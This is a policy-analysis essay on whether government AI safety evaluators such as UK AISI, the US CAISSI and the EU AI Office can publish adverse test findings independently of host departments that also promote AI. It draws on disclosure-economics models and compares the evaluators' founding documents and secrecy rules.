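# Publication independence of AI safety evaluators housed inside government departments

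## What government AI evaluators do and who decides what they publish

A government AI evaluator is a state unit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre. The US centre started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. AI companies also test their own models, but outsiders cannot verify the results, and some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave both reasons for having a public body.

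UK AISI provides information to ministers, other governments, developers and the public, though the public sees only what is published. It is not a regulator and cannot approve or block a model. It takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

An evaluator's host department is the ministry or central office that employs its staff and controls its budget. Some host departments also have a promotional mandate, meaning a duty to help an industry grow, attract investment or increase the use of its products. Britain has linked safety and promotion from the start. The founding paper said the institute's safety work was expected to increase the adoption of advanced AI in the country. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, opened a statement about the institute with the government's plan for one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, and presented handling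 risk as a condition of that plan (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The American centre has a similar double role. In May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that then housed the centre, described it as industry's primary point of contact within the US government (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

The department hosting UK AISI was changing in late 2026. On 23 September the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, announced that the institute had a new vice-chair, who would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). In October the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published the AI minister's speech, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*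 (2026). Yet on 30 November the institute's website still placed it within DSIT.

### What a model evaluation is

DSIT defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, and added that it is not a pass/fail test. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four main techniques in an early account of its approach. Testers can put large sets of questions to a model and compare its answers with those of other models. They can red-team the model by asking experts to try to get harmful help from it. They can run an uplift study, which compares what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as a search engine. They can also give the model tools and a goal and see how far it gets by itself.

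A December 2026 test is an example of the last kind. It used Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and UK AISI built this one in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. An earlier range imitated a small, weakly defended company, but Zero Energy has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result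 shows what the models could do for someone who had got past those safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

A pre-deployment test happens before the public can use the model. The developer has to hand the model over, often in a version with reduced safeguards, and the evaluator has to work fast so that it can report back while the developer can still change something. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year, gives a timeline of one to two weeks for a light automated round, including the report, and several weeks for the deepest kind. A test of a released model comes too late to inform changes before release, but it shows how the product performs in actual use, and the evaluator can get the same access as any customer. Pre-deployment findings are therefore more useful, but they also depend more on the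 developer's consent and on confidentiality. The institute gave each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and restricted information to staff who needed it.

### From the test to the public page

Suppose a team finds that a simple trick defeats the safeguards of a model that will launch in three weeks. This is an adverse finding, a test result that is unwelcome to a developer or the host department, or inconvenient for government policy. It may be all of these if ministers have just announced a partnership with the company. Several people will handle the finding before the public sees anything. UK AISI has described the early steps. The later ones are a ministry's ordinary procedures, and how strictly they apply will vary from one finding to another.

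Testers draft the report, and at UK AISI they do much of this work before the test. Staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they receive the model, including the form of the headline statements they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers comment at this point. The institute adopted this "preregistration" for quality control under time pressure, but it also makes a result harder to drop quietly, because colleagues already know what the report was going to cover. The testers and their directors can still delay the finding by asking for more runs, soften it with caveats, or stop it because they think the evidence is too thin, and often they will be right to do so.

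The developer sees the report next. The company needs the details to fix the fault, and it will want to check the text for trade secrets, since UK AISI has said it restricts the proprietary information it publishes. A company can delay a report by answering slowly or disputing the method. It can also soften the report by getting details removed as commercially sensitive, perhaps including those readers need to understand the finding. Whether it can stop publication depends on its agreement with the evaluator. Even a company with no veto has some leverage, because the evaluator will want access to its next model.

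Security officials then review whether the text would help an attacker. There are good reasons for this step. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry, advises evaluators to withhold test material on weapons and cyber-attacks, methods for defeating safeguards, and questions that would become useless once developers could train on them. It also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer, who may need the full details of a vulnerability. Nearly everything on its list concerns the design of the test, and nothing on it justifies hiding the fact that a model failed. But security officials can block an entire report, and they may be unable to explain why in public. In the United States, NIST's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and a finding from such a test stays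 secret until someone clears it for release.

The press office then chooses the publication date, the title and the summary, and most readers will see only the title and summary. It can delay a report until a convenient time and soften the wording, though a refusal to publish would normally come from someone more senior. Press officers serve the department as a whole. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents "the government" as the publisher of the institute's results, and lists highlighting the institute's world-leading technical work as one reason for publishing them. That is a normal aim for a government, but it gives press officers no reason to hurry out a result that makes the department look bad.

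Finally, ministers and their advisers often get pre-release access, meaning they see a finding before the public does. This does little harm if the rules only let them prepare a response, but otherwise a minister can delay the report, ask for changes or block its release. A minister can also bring a finding far more attention than the evaluator could. On 29 November 2026 UK AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the next day his office published the letter (AI Security Institute (2026)) while the institute posted it on its own site as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, an uncomfortable message for a government that promotes AI. But The Straits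 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham was asking for an international agreement on AI at the same time, so the letter supported his policy. The letter is good evidence that UK AISI can deliver bad news about the technology, but weak evidence about what happens when the bad news concerns the government's own choices.

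Evaluators can publish on a release calendar, a schedule announced in advance that fixes when findings appear, regardless of their content. Without one, outsiders have no set date by which to tell that a report is missing.

### Five ways to lose a finding

Suppressing a finished report is the most dramatic case, but a finding can also be dropped earlier or published with most of its content missing.

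Some results go unpublished because the test is never run. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). It said American systems had to be secure before partners saw the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Anthropic then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration had changed its mind by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies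 to share models. Any model that launched in those 17 days without a British pre-deployment test can never have one. Evaluators can also leave tests undone by choice. UK AISI said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every released model and chose among them by estimated risk, and a unit that has to choose can avoid a subject that looks likely to cause trouble.

**The team never writes up the result.** It has the data but has moved on to the next launch. UK AISI promised in 2024 to publish only "a select portion" of its results, so it can leave some unwritten without breaking that promise. A published count of tests helps a little. NIST announced in May 2026 that its centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, and anyone can compare that number with the number of public reports. But the comparison doesn't show whether the missing results were bad,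 dull or secret.

Delays in publishing matter more in AI evaluation than in slower-moving fields. A model first completed UK AISI's small, weakly defended cyber range in April 2026, and by 1 December two models had solved the hardened one. A report held back for those eight months would have been out of date when it was published, and the developer would already have made the launch decision that the finding might have changed.

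The same result can be worded in very different ways. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, an official could truthfully write that it defeats the institute's hardest test every time, or that it succeeded in a small number of simulated runs with its safeguards off. The statistics also leave room for interpretation. If the runs were independent, 12 out of 12 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as about 74%. ISED recommends that evaluators publish such ranges along with the limits of the test. Readers need this information to correct for a slanted summary.

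**The finding appears only in aggregate.** UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests into an overview of trends. Aggregates help show where the technology is going, and they protect commercial secrets. But a statement that safeguards across the industry have weaknesses doesn't pressure any particular company or help customers choose between products. UK AISI can also publish results for named models, as it did on the Zero Energy page.

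### Independence, and from whom

Publication independence is an evaluator's power to decide whether, when and in what words to release a finding. It is formal when a law, charter or binding rule grants it, and actual when the evaluator exercises it in practice, whatever the rules say. A unit can have either kind without the other. Ministers may let a unit with no charter publish freely because they value the credit or fear that its scientists would resign in public. A director who wants to be reappointed may withhold findings even when a strong statute protects the unit's right to publish them.

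An evaluator can be independent of AI companies but not of ministers. In 2024 UK AISI called itself "an independent evaluator" in the same document that described it as part of DSIT. The two statements are consistent if independence means freedom from the companies, and the founding paper did refer to evaluations independent of commercial pressures. A government unit has no product to sell, but it needs the companies' goodwill to get their models. Even with guaranteed access to every model, it would still have a minister above it.

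Security agencies are the third party, and the hardest to keep at a distance, because access to their knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a state evaluator. A growth ministry worries about frightening investors, while security agencies worry about helping attackers and perhaps about revealing what they know. Either concern can keep a report from being published. Moving an evaluator from a department that promotes AI to a security agency would therefore remove one conflict of interest but might still reduce what it publishes.

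eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the AI bill planned under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, would have turned Britain's institute into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run from day to day. The case for that plan assumes that whoever controls an evaluator's budget and promotions will get unwelcome findings suppressed, whatever the written rules. The rival view is that housing evaluators in a department that promotes AI does little damage if binding rules settle who may see a draft, what they may change and when it is published. If the first view is right, evaluators in such departments should leave adverse findings unpublished even where the publication rules are strong. If the second is right, this should happen mainly where the rules are weak or missing, including at arm's-length bodies.

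## Theory: why a department might suppress a finding, and what its silence reveals

A host department might want to hold back a finding because of capture, a familiar explanation in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Economists have another explanation, which applies even when everyone involved is honest and wants the evaluator to succeed.

### Goals that are easy to count

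In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who have several duties, some easier to measure than others. Their examples include a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, but critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills because the tests measured only basic skills.

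In the model, the employee divides attention among tasks, and the employer measures the results with some random error. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for what the employer can measure. If the burden on the employee depends only on the total attention spent, a bigger bonus for one task pulls attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the smaller that bonus should be, and sometimes a flat wage is best.

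*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applied this reasoning to US federal agencies, with Congress as the employer. Agencies often have competing goals. The Federal Aviation Administration has to encourage civil aviation and keep it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration has to review new drugs promptly and make sure they are safe. Congress can't pay an agency a bonus, but it can change the agency's budget, narrow its powers or call its head to an unpleasant hearing, and the president can remove political appointees. Biber concluded that agencies will tend to neglect a hard-to-measure goal that gets in the way of an easily measured one. This can happen without capture, and even if the agency wants exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure of that and has to judge the agency by what it can measure.

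A department that promotes AI and also runs an evaluator has two goals that can conflict, attracting investment and preventing harm. When a company agrees to build a data centre, the minister can announce a sum of money and a number of jobs the same day. The main benefit of publishing an adverse finding is preventing harm, but nobody can prove that the report did so. The department therefore tends to favour investment when the two goals conflict.

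Promoting AI and evaluating its safety don't always conflict. In the founding paper for its institute, the British government expected safety work to increase the adoption of AI, which would make the two goals complementary. That is plausible for safety research in general and for good test results, but much less so for a report that a company's safeguards failed, published while that company is deciding where to invest. A department that promotes AI may therefore fund its evaluator generously and still hold back particular findings, so a large budget is poor evidence of publication independence.

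Counting the evaluator's output doesn't solve the problem either. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality. Similarly, an evaluator judged by how many tests it completes has a reason to run many quick ones, but no reason to publish awkward results.

Their model suggests putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For governments, this would mean separating the evaluator from the promoters. Biber warns that splitting an agency is often infeasible because its goals are too closely connected. He also considers having a second agency watch the first, either with the power to block its decisions or with only the power to comment on them, an arrangement he takes from DeShazo and Freeman's *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (2005). Commenting takes fewer resources, but it works only through persuasion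 and political pressure. UK AISI is closer to a commenter, since it can't block a model, and it loses much of its leverage if the department can keep its comments private.

### Self-censorship

Findings can disappear without anyone ordering it. Staff notice which reports ministers welcomed and whose careers went well afterwards. A tester who expects trouble may then ask for more runs or add more caveats than the evidence requires.

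A department can suppress many adverse findings without anyone ordering it, because small amounts of caution add up. If each finding must pass through five people in turn, and each person stops one in ten of those that reach them, only about 59% will be published.

How much a hierarchy discourages people from passing on information is uncertain. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm*, wrote that two bodies of research led to seemingly conflicting predictions, both untested. They studied managers in companies, so their work is only a rough guide to how government scientists behave.

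Self-censorship is also hard to detect. A request for official documents will turn up no instruction to suppress a report, because there was none, and a minister can truthfully tell parliament that he has never blocked one. Rules that stop ministers from editing drafts won't help if staff have already softened them.

### Silence as an admission

Two papers from 1981 give a reason to expect suppression to fail. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* describes a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent or be vague, but can't lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples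 therefore does best by stating the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never has to accept less than the full truth would earn him. But buyers who understand how he chooses what to reveal value products correctly on average, so his average earnings across all the products he might be selling can't exceed what the full truth would bring. Every product must therefore sell as if the buyer knew everything relevant.

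The same reasoning applies to a department that has tested a model. If it stays silent, readers assume the worst, so a department with a mediocre result should publish it to avoid suspicion of a terrible one. Economists call this unravelling because each disclosure makes the remaining silence look worse.

The argument works only if readers are suspicious enough of silence, and in practice they may not be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI evaluations seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a missing report contained.

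Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A press office that chooses which results go into a summary can do the same, even if the full report is honest.

Publishing can also have drawbacks for a department. It might have to spend weeks removing details that would help attackers, or it might anger a company whose next model the evaluator wants to test. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) expresses the decision as a rule: publish if *x* − *c* ≥ *s*, where *x* is how good the news is, *c* is the disclosure cost, and *s* is the value that outsiders assign to silence. The disclosure cost can be negative if silence brings a penalty, such as a damaging leak. Outsiders don't know *c*, so they can't tell whether a silent department is hiding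 bad news or has a good result with a high disclosure cost.

### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Milgrom noted that his argument also assumes the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. One of his explanations is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no information.

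In Grossman's apple example, suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that one seller in five doesn't know how many are in the box. Buyers can then no longer be certain that an unlabelled box is bad. The standard equation for this case, which Bertomeu and colleagues reproduce, gives a cut-off of about 31 apples. Informed sellers with fewer than that stay silent, because buyers value an unlabelled box at about 31 apples. Although most sellers know their number, those with poor boxes can therefore hide among the few who don't.

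A similar calculation works for AI models. Suppose that 30% of models would give an adverse finding if someone tested them. The department publishes 90% of good results and 20% of adverse ones. Take 1,000 models. If the evaluator tests them all and everyone knows it, the results are:

- 700 good results, of which the department publishes 630 and withholds 70;
- 300 adverse results, of which it publishes 60 and withholds 240.

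The department is silent about 310 models, 240 of which had adverse results. If the department is silent about a model, the chance that it had an adverse result is therefore about 77%, up from 30% before taking the silence into account.

Now suppose the evaluator tests only half of the models, chosen at random, and nobody outside knows which. The department withholds 35 good and 120 adverse results. It also publishes nothing about the 500 untested models, 150 of which would have given an adverse finding. It is therefore silent about 655 models, and 270 of them, or about 41%, are bad. The department treats its results exactly as before, but its silence about a model is now only a slightly worse sign than having no information.

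The table gives the same calculation for other shares. The last column is the chance that the department is withholding a finished adverse finding in a particular case where it has stayed silent. Someone accusing the department of suppression would have to show that it withheld such a finding.

| Share of models tested | Chance that a model with no report is bad | Chance that the department is withholding an adverse finding |
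|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 77% |
| 90% | 65% | 57% |
| 75% | 53% | 37% |
| 50% | 41% | 18% |
| 25% | 34% | 7% |

If half of the models were tested, someone who picked a model without a published result at random and accused the department of suppressing one would be wrong more than four times out of five. Even if the department published every good result and no adverse ones, only 46% of the models without a published result would be bad. If readers knew which models the evaluator had tested, they could identify every bad model among them under the same policy.

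An evaluator should therefore name the models it will test before it knows the results, because a department that announces tests afterwards can leave out those that went badly. Publishing only a total count is much less useful. The 41% figure is based on the assumption that readers already know half of the models were tested, but not which ones.

Announcing tests in advance could reveal a product that a company hasn't launched, which is presumably one reason why UK AISI has used code names. The evaluator could instead promise to list every test on the day the model is released. A department could also skip a test that looks likely to embarrass it, so the choice of which models to test needs some protection too.

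The public may still see only part of a test that has been announced. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a sender who can hide a period of poor returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. An evaluator could similarly claim to have done 12 runs when it had done 30. Stating the number of planned runs in advance would make that harder.

### Why a government might tie its own hands

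A government also has a selfish reason to let its evaluator publish bad news. If readers understand the department's habits, suppression moves suspicion from bad models to good ones without lowering the average, which stays at 30% in the example however much the department withholds. When half of the models are tested in secret, readers put the chance that an untested model is bad at 41%, although the true rate for untested models is 30%. Suppression therefore harms companies with sound products while protecting the others. A government that wants to attract good AI companies could help them by giving up the power to suppress.

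Grossman showed that when a seller could offer a full warranty but offers less, rational buyers will suspect an attempt to mislead them. Similarly, a government that refuses to commit to publishing gives people reason to suspect it is hiding something. The comparison is imperfect, because a government may also refuse for security reasons unrelated to embarrassment.

A department that promises to publish findings may be tempted to break the promise long before it benefits from keeping it. A reputation for candour takes years to build, while an adverse finding can spoil a minister's announcement next week, and the minister may have left the job before the reputation is worth anything. The promise is therefore credible only if breaking it has serious consequences or is difficult, for example because a law gives the decision to someone else. A voluntary statement that the evaluator is independent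 does little to meet this condition, because a department can easily make one and then ignore it.

This argument also depends on readers noticing suppression and holding it against the government. If readers are as trusting as many participants in Jin and colleagues' experiment, a department can gain from withholding bad results for a long time.

### What closeness to power can buy

Another defence of keeping evaluators inside government is that, although they will publish less, they may get secret information, a secure budget, and ministers who listen to them. They may also get better access to models, because companies worry less about a test whose results can stay private.

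Work on evaluators who sit inside AI companies, as staff of the non-profit evaluator METR have done in pilot projects, gives some support to this last point. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that limits on public disclosure may make developers more willing to host such assessments. It also says that very limited disclosure leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the developer dealt with the problems. One compromise it discusses gives the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the report and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. This work concerns closeness to companies, so it doesn't show whether closeness to ministers improves access. UK AISI's place in government didn't prevent the interruption of its access to American models in September 2026.

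On the earlier figures, an outside body that gets access to 10 models and publishes everything will release three adverse findings. An insider whose department publishes only 20% of adverse findings has to test 50 models to release the same number. The insider will also know about 12 other bad models. If it can persuade the companies to fix those in private, the public may be safer than with the outsider, but if it can't, the public is worse off, because nobody outside has been warned about them. The three findings the department releases will probably also be the least embarrassing of the 15.

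### What would count as evidence

In the worked example, the department suppresses most bad results but still publishes some, so a few published adverse findings don't prove independence. Bertomeu and colleagues found the same mixture in company earnings forecasts, which include a substantial amount of bad news even though managers are free to withhold it. The share of adverse findings among published results is more useful. In the example, it would be about 9%, against a true rate of 30%. But outsiders can make that comparison only if they have another estimate of the true rate, perhaps from a different evaluator's tests of the same models.

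The multiple-goal theory would gain support if findings about companies that a government was courting went unpublished, or came out late, more often than similar findings about other companies. It would be stronger evidence if the same evaluator's publication record changed in this way after its department acquired a promotional mandate, provided that the mix of models and tests stayed much the same. The theory would lose support if adverse findings appeared just as quickly whatever the department's interests.

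The best evidence that a government has made a credible commitment to publish would be a case where ministers tried to block a finding and failed. A report they were happy to release is little evidence of whether they could have blocked it. It would also help to know whether companies and foreign governments trust an evaluator's good results more when it has a record of publishing bad ones, since that trust is what the government is supposed to gain from the commitment.

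Those who defend housing evaluators inside government should be able to point to models that an outside body couldn't have tested, and to faults that companies fixed because of a private report. Access doesn't justify giving up some freedom to publish if the evaluator learns a great deal but the public learns nothing and the product stays the same.

Detecting self-censorship requires evidence from inside the evaluator. Anonymous staff surveys could reveal it, as could early drafts that were blunter than the published versions, or former employees who describe the same results more harshly after they leave. Uneven standards of proof could also be a sign. If staff require 30 runs before reporting that safeguards failed but only 10 before reporting that they held, scientific caution does not fully explain the difference.

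## What founding documents, testing agreements and secrecy rules allow

A department's promise to publish bad news is credible only if it is hard to break. Such a promise would naturally appear in the law or policy paper that created the evaluator, or in the agreements under which companies hand over their models. The main founding texts of the British, American and European evaluators don't contain one. They allow officials to publish findings, but they set no deadline and give the evaluator no right to publish against its department's wishes.

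The table compares six evaluators. "Not stated" means that the founding text or mission statement does not cover the point, and "unclear" marks a point that still needs checking.

| Evaluator | Host department | Promotional mandate | Legal basis | Who appoints the head | Who controls the budget | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | DSIT at its founding; ties to the Cabinet Office since autumn 2026 | Increase adoption of advanced AI | Government policy paper, 2023 | Not stated | The government, as long as the institute shows a need for the money | Not stated |
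| US CAISSI | Commerce Department | Be industry's main contact in government; resist burdensome foreign regulation | Commerce secretary's direction, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Speed up the development and use of AI; support competitiveness | Commission decision, 2024; AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | No rule in the founding decision, Article 92 of the AI Act or the 2026 evaluation rules |
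| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | A state research institute, ETRI, under the science ministry | The ministry also fosters the AI industry | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Unclear; the science ministry announced the appointment | Unclear | Unclear |
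| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Four more countries have their own arrangements for AI safety evaluation. Singapore gave the work to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024, and Canada opened an institute in its industry ministry the same year. In early 2025 France set up a network of existing public bodies, run jointly by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. India announced an institute at about the same time as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to build up the country's AI industry. Canada, France and Singapore belong to the international network of government evaluators, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) does not list India as a member. Any of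 the four may have a publication rule, but the table leaves them out because each country's own documents need to be checked first.

### What Britain promised in 2023

In the founding paper, DSIT promised that the institute would make its work "available to the world" and wrote that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". DSIT was more cautious in the detailed passages, where it wrote that the institute would "appropriately share" its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. Companies would give the institute's researchers access so that they could carry out "unhindered safety evaluations and share the results, as appropriate".

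The paper doesn't define "appropriate" or name anyone who would decide what it means. A reasonable official might read it as permission to leave out instructions that would help a criminal, while a nervous one might use it to hold back a report in the week of an investment summit. "Unhindered" applies only to the testing. If the institute told ministers and the company about a dangerous fault but never told the public, it could still argue that it had shared the finding appropriately.

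Three months later the AI Safety Institute was more specific and more frank about what it would publish. It planned to release only some of its results, restrict "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information", and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. But "sensitive" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", since a result can be sensitive simply because it embarrasses someone.

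The founding paper also left the institute dependent on the government for money. DSIT promised to maintain funding at the 2024/25 level every year until the end of the decade if the institute demonstrated a continued need for it. This is an ordinary condition for public spending, but the government would judge whether the institute had met it. The paper named a chair and announced a search for a chief executive, but gave neither a fixed term or protection from dismissal. Because the paper is a policy statement presented to Parliament and not a law, a later government can abandon it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

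### The American mission statement

The US centre's mission statement gives it a more obvious conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties. It refers to AI as "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for it. One duty is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Another is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

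Suppose the centre finds that a leading American model gives useful help with cyber-attacks. Its evaluation duty requires it to measure this accurately. If it publishes the result, a foreign regulator can cite it to justify new rules on that model, which the centre may then have to argue against. The centre could avoid this problem by keeping the result inside the government.

An adverse finding about a Chinese model creates no such difficulty. The centre has a separate duty to look for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in "adversary" systems, and a bad result there also helps American companies compete. In November 2026 the news item on the centre's page was its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The mission statement gives staff a reason to publish bad news about foreign models sooner, though one item is far too little to show a pattern.

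One argument for combining the two jobs is that a foreign government might drop plans for its own rules if it trusted American testing, and it would have more reason to trust a centre that sometimes published bad results about American models. An official who accepted this argument would see candour as part of resisting regulation. But the benefit would come slowly, while a foreign regulator could quote a damaging report the next day.

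The focus on unclassified evaluations should help publication, because nobody has to declassify the results first. However, the six duties don't include publishing, and nothing in the mission statement prevented the publication halt in 2026.

### Compulsory testing in the European Union

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers to obtain models. It can also fail to publish what it learns.

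*Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the office inside the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, and under that department's annual management plan. Its staff include DG CNECT officials, and its operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding programme for digital technology. The office must develop ways of testing AI models and investigate possible breaches of the rules. The decision also requires it to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to European competitiveness.

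The office therefore has a promotional mandate of its own, as well as its department's. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry (Kroet, 2024). Her official biography, IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI*, says she is responsible both for implementing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and for strategies to develop AI and spread its use. In 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The same director would have to deal with both a bad test result and its effect on the industry strategy, though none of this is evidence that anyone has suppressed a finding.

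Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company has complied with the AI Act when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate risks that would affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and for any access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do. British testers do not have these powers and rely on the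 company's consent.

The 2026 regulation has no article on publishing the results, and Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to release them. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run a test, but the regulation defines their independence in relation to AI companies, based on shared ownership, shared staff and contracts during the previous 12 months. The experts must protect confidential information and have no right to publish a report that the Commission prefers to withhold.

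Compulsory access means the office doesn't have to depend on companies' goodwill, but it also gives the office a legal reason not to publish, because an evaluation can lead to a fine and early publication might damage the case. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Investigative steps can extend the limit to ten years, or longer if the case goes to court, and much of the evidence might be useless to the public by then.

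Article 78 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces, protects trade secrets, investigations, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. These protections don't affect the authorities' rights and obligations to issue warnings, so the Commission could warn the public about a dangerous model without publishing its file on that model. Article 78 permits such a warning but doesn't require it.

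### Japan, South Korea and Australia

Japan's institute describes its purpose in openly promotional terms. In the presentation *JAI-Trust* (Murakami, 2026), the institute's director said it aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. She also listed preventing harm to people's lives and property among its roles.

Japanese companies help shape AISI Japan's tests. The institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) describes a group of AI businesses, including the telecoms company NTT, that advises on its testing tool. The report warns about both unsafe AI that harms users and safe AI that is so inconvenient that nobody wants it. It makes sense to consult companies because they know a lot about how their products fail, but a company that helps design a test can steer it away from an awkward subject long before there are any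 findings to suppress.

AISI Japan does publish, and its *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers its work on testing methods and guides, international standards, foreign cooperation and industry. But a guide to testing rarely embarrasses a named company, so publishing many guides is little evidence of what would happen to an adverse finding. The wider legal setting also favours promotion, as the AI law on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office is meant to promote AI research, development and use.

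South Korea wrote its AI safety institute into law. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the act called on the science minister to establish, designate or operate the institute, which had already opened in November 2024, before the act became law. The act's purpose clause, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), combines protecting human rights and dignity with strengthening national competitiveness. KLRI (2026), a Korean institute that translates legislation, lists the act's contents as amended in January 2026. Article 12 covers the safety institute, and the next chapter covers developing AI technology and fostering the industry.

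Establishing an institute by statute protects it from quiet abolition, but its findings are protected only if the statute covers publication. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, urged lawmakers to amend Article 12 of the country's AI law so that the institute would test models already in use and publish what it found. This suggests that the article, as first enacted, gave the institute no clear mandate to do so.

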